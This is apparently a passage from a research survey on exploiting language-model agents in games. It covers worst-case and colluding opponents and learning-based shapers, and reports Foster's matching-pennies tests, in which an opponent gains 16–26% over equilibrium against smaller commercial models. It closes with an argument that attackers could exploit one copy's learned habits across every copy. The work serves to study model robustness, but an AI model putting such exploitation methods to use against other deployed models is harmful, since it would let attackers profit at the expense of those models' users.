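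A best response also may not be the opponent that hurts the agent most. In the stag hunt, the best response to a player who always hunts stag is to do the same, so the gain is zero and both players earn 4. But a partner who hunts hare, by mistake or out of spite, leaves the stag hunter with nothing. To measure the worst case, researchers would have to train a second opponent that is rewarded for lowering the agent's payoff.

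In games with three or more players, testing an agent against a single exploiter doesn't show how much several exploiters could gain by working together. In Liar's Poker, Dewey and colleagues measured how much one player could gain against two copies of Solly, but not how much two colluding players could take from one copy. A Diplomacy test with one exploiter against six copies of an agent has the same limitation.

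Agents that keep learning can also be exploited through how they learn, which a test against frozen weights cannot measure. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained shapers that exploited their opponents this way.

### Tests on models from leading developers

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano were not their developer's strongest models, and Piche and colleagues ran both at low reasoning effort. Foster tested more recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are also smaller than their developers' flagships. Instead of training an exploiter, Foster played the best fixed choice against each model's sampled replies, which is enough in a game with two options.

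In Foster's version of matching pennies, one player, Row, wants to match and the other, Column, wants to mismatch. Row's prize for matching on Top, one of the two options, is 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount, and every other prize is 1 or 2 times that amount. At equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time whatever its prize, because Column's payoffs don't change. At the highest prize, GPT-6 Luna chose Top 97.5% of the time. Column can then earn an average of 1.975 times the base amount by always choosing the other option, 32% more than the 1.5 it earns at equilibrium.

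The models also played with access to a tool that returned random numbers. The table shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff the opponent earned, in percent, averaged over both roles and all prizes. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Upper limit with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) | 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) | 18.5 |
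| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) | 15.5 |

The last column gives a statistical upper limit on what an opponent who knew the model's exact probabilities could gain. These limits are high because Foster collected only ten replies per prompt from these models and used half of them to choose the opponent's response. With the tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 may play close to equilibrium, but the data don't rule out a substantial weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash remained exploitable partly because it often didn't use the tool. At the highest prize, it requested a random number in only 38% of its decisions.

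Foster's games are constant-sum only when Row's prize is at its lowest. At higher prizes, the opponent's gain does not exactly equal the model's loss.

Neither Foster nor Piche and colleagues tested a commercial model that had trained on the game it was playing. The language models that trained in multi-agent games and then faced opponents trained against them are much smaller, such as the Advantage Alignment agents (7 billion parameters) and the Among Us crew (1.5 billion). GPT-Red is a much larger test of a production model's security, but OpenAI did not train it against the finished GPT-5.6.

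Cost is one obstacle for outside researchers. If a flagship model costs 50 times as much per token as GPT-5 nano, repeating the $300 experiment would cost $15,000 per seed, and more at a higher reasoning effort. Attackers might find the expense easier to justify because, as Foster points out, an opponent who learns one copy's habits may be able to exploit them in every other copy of the same model.
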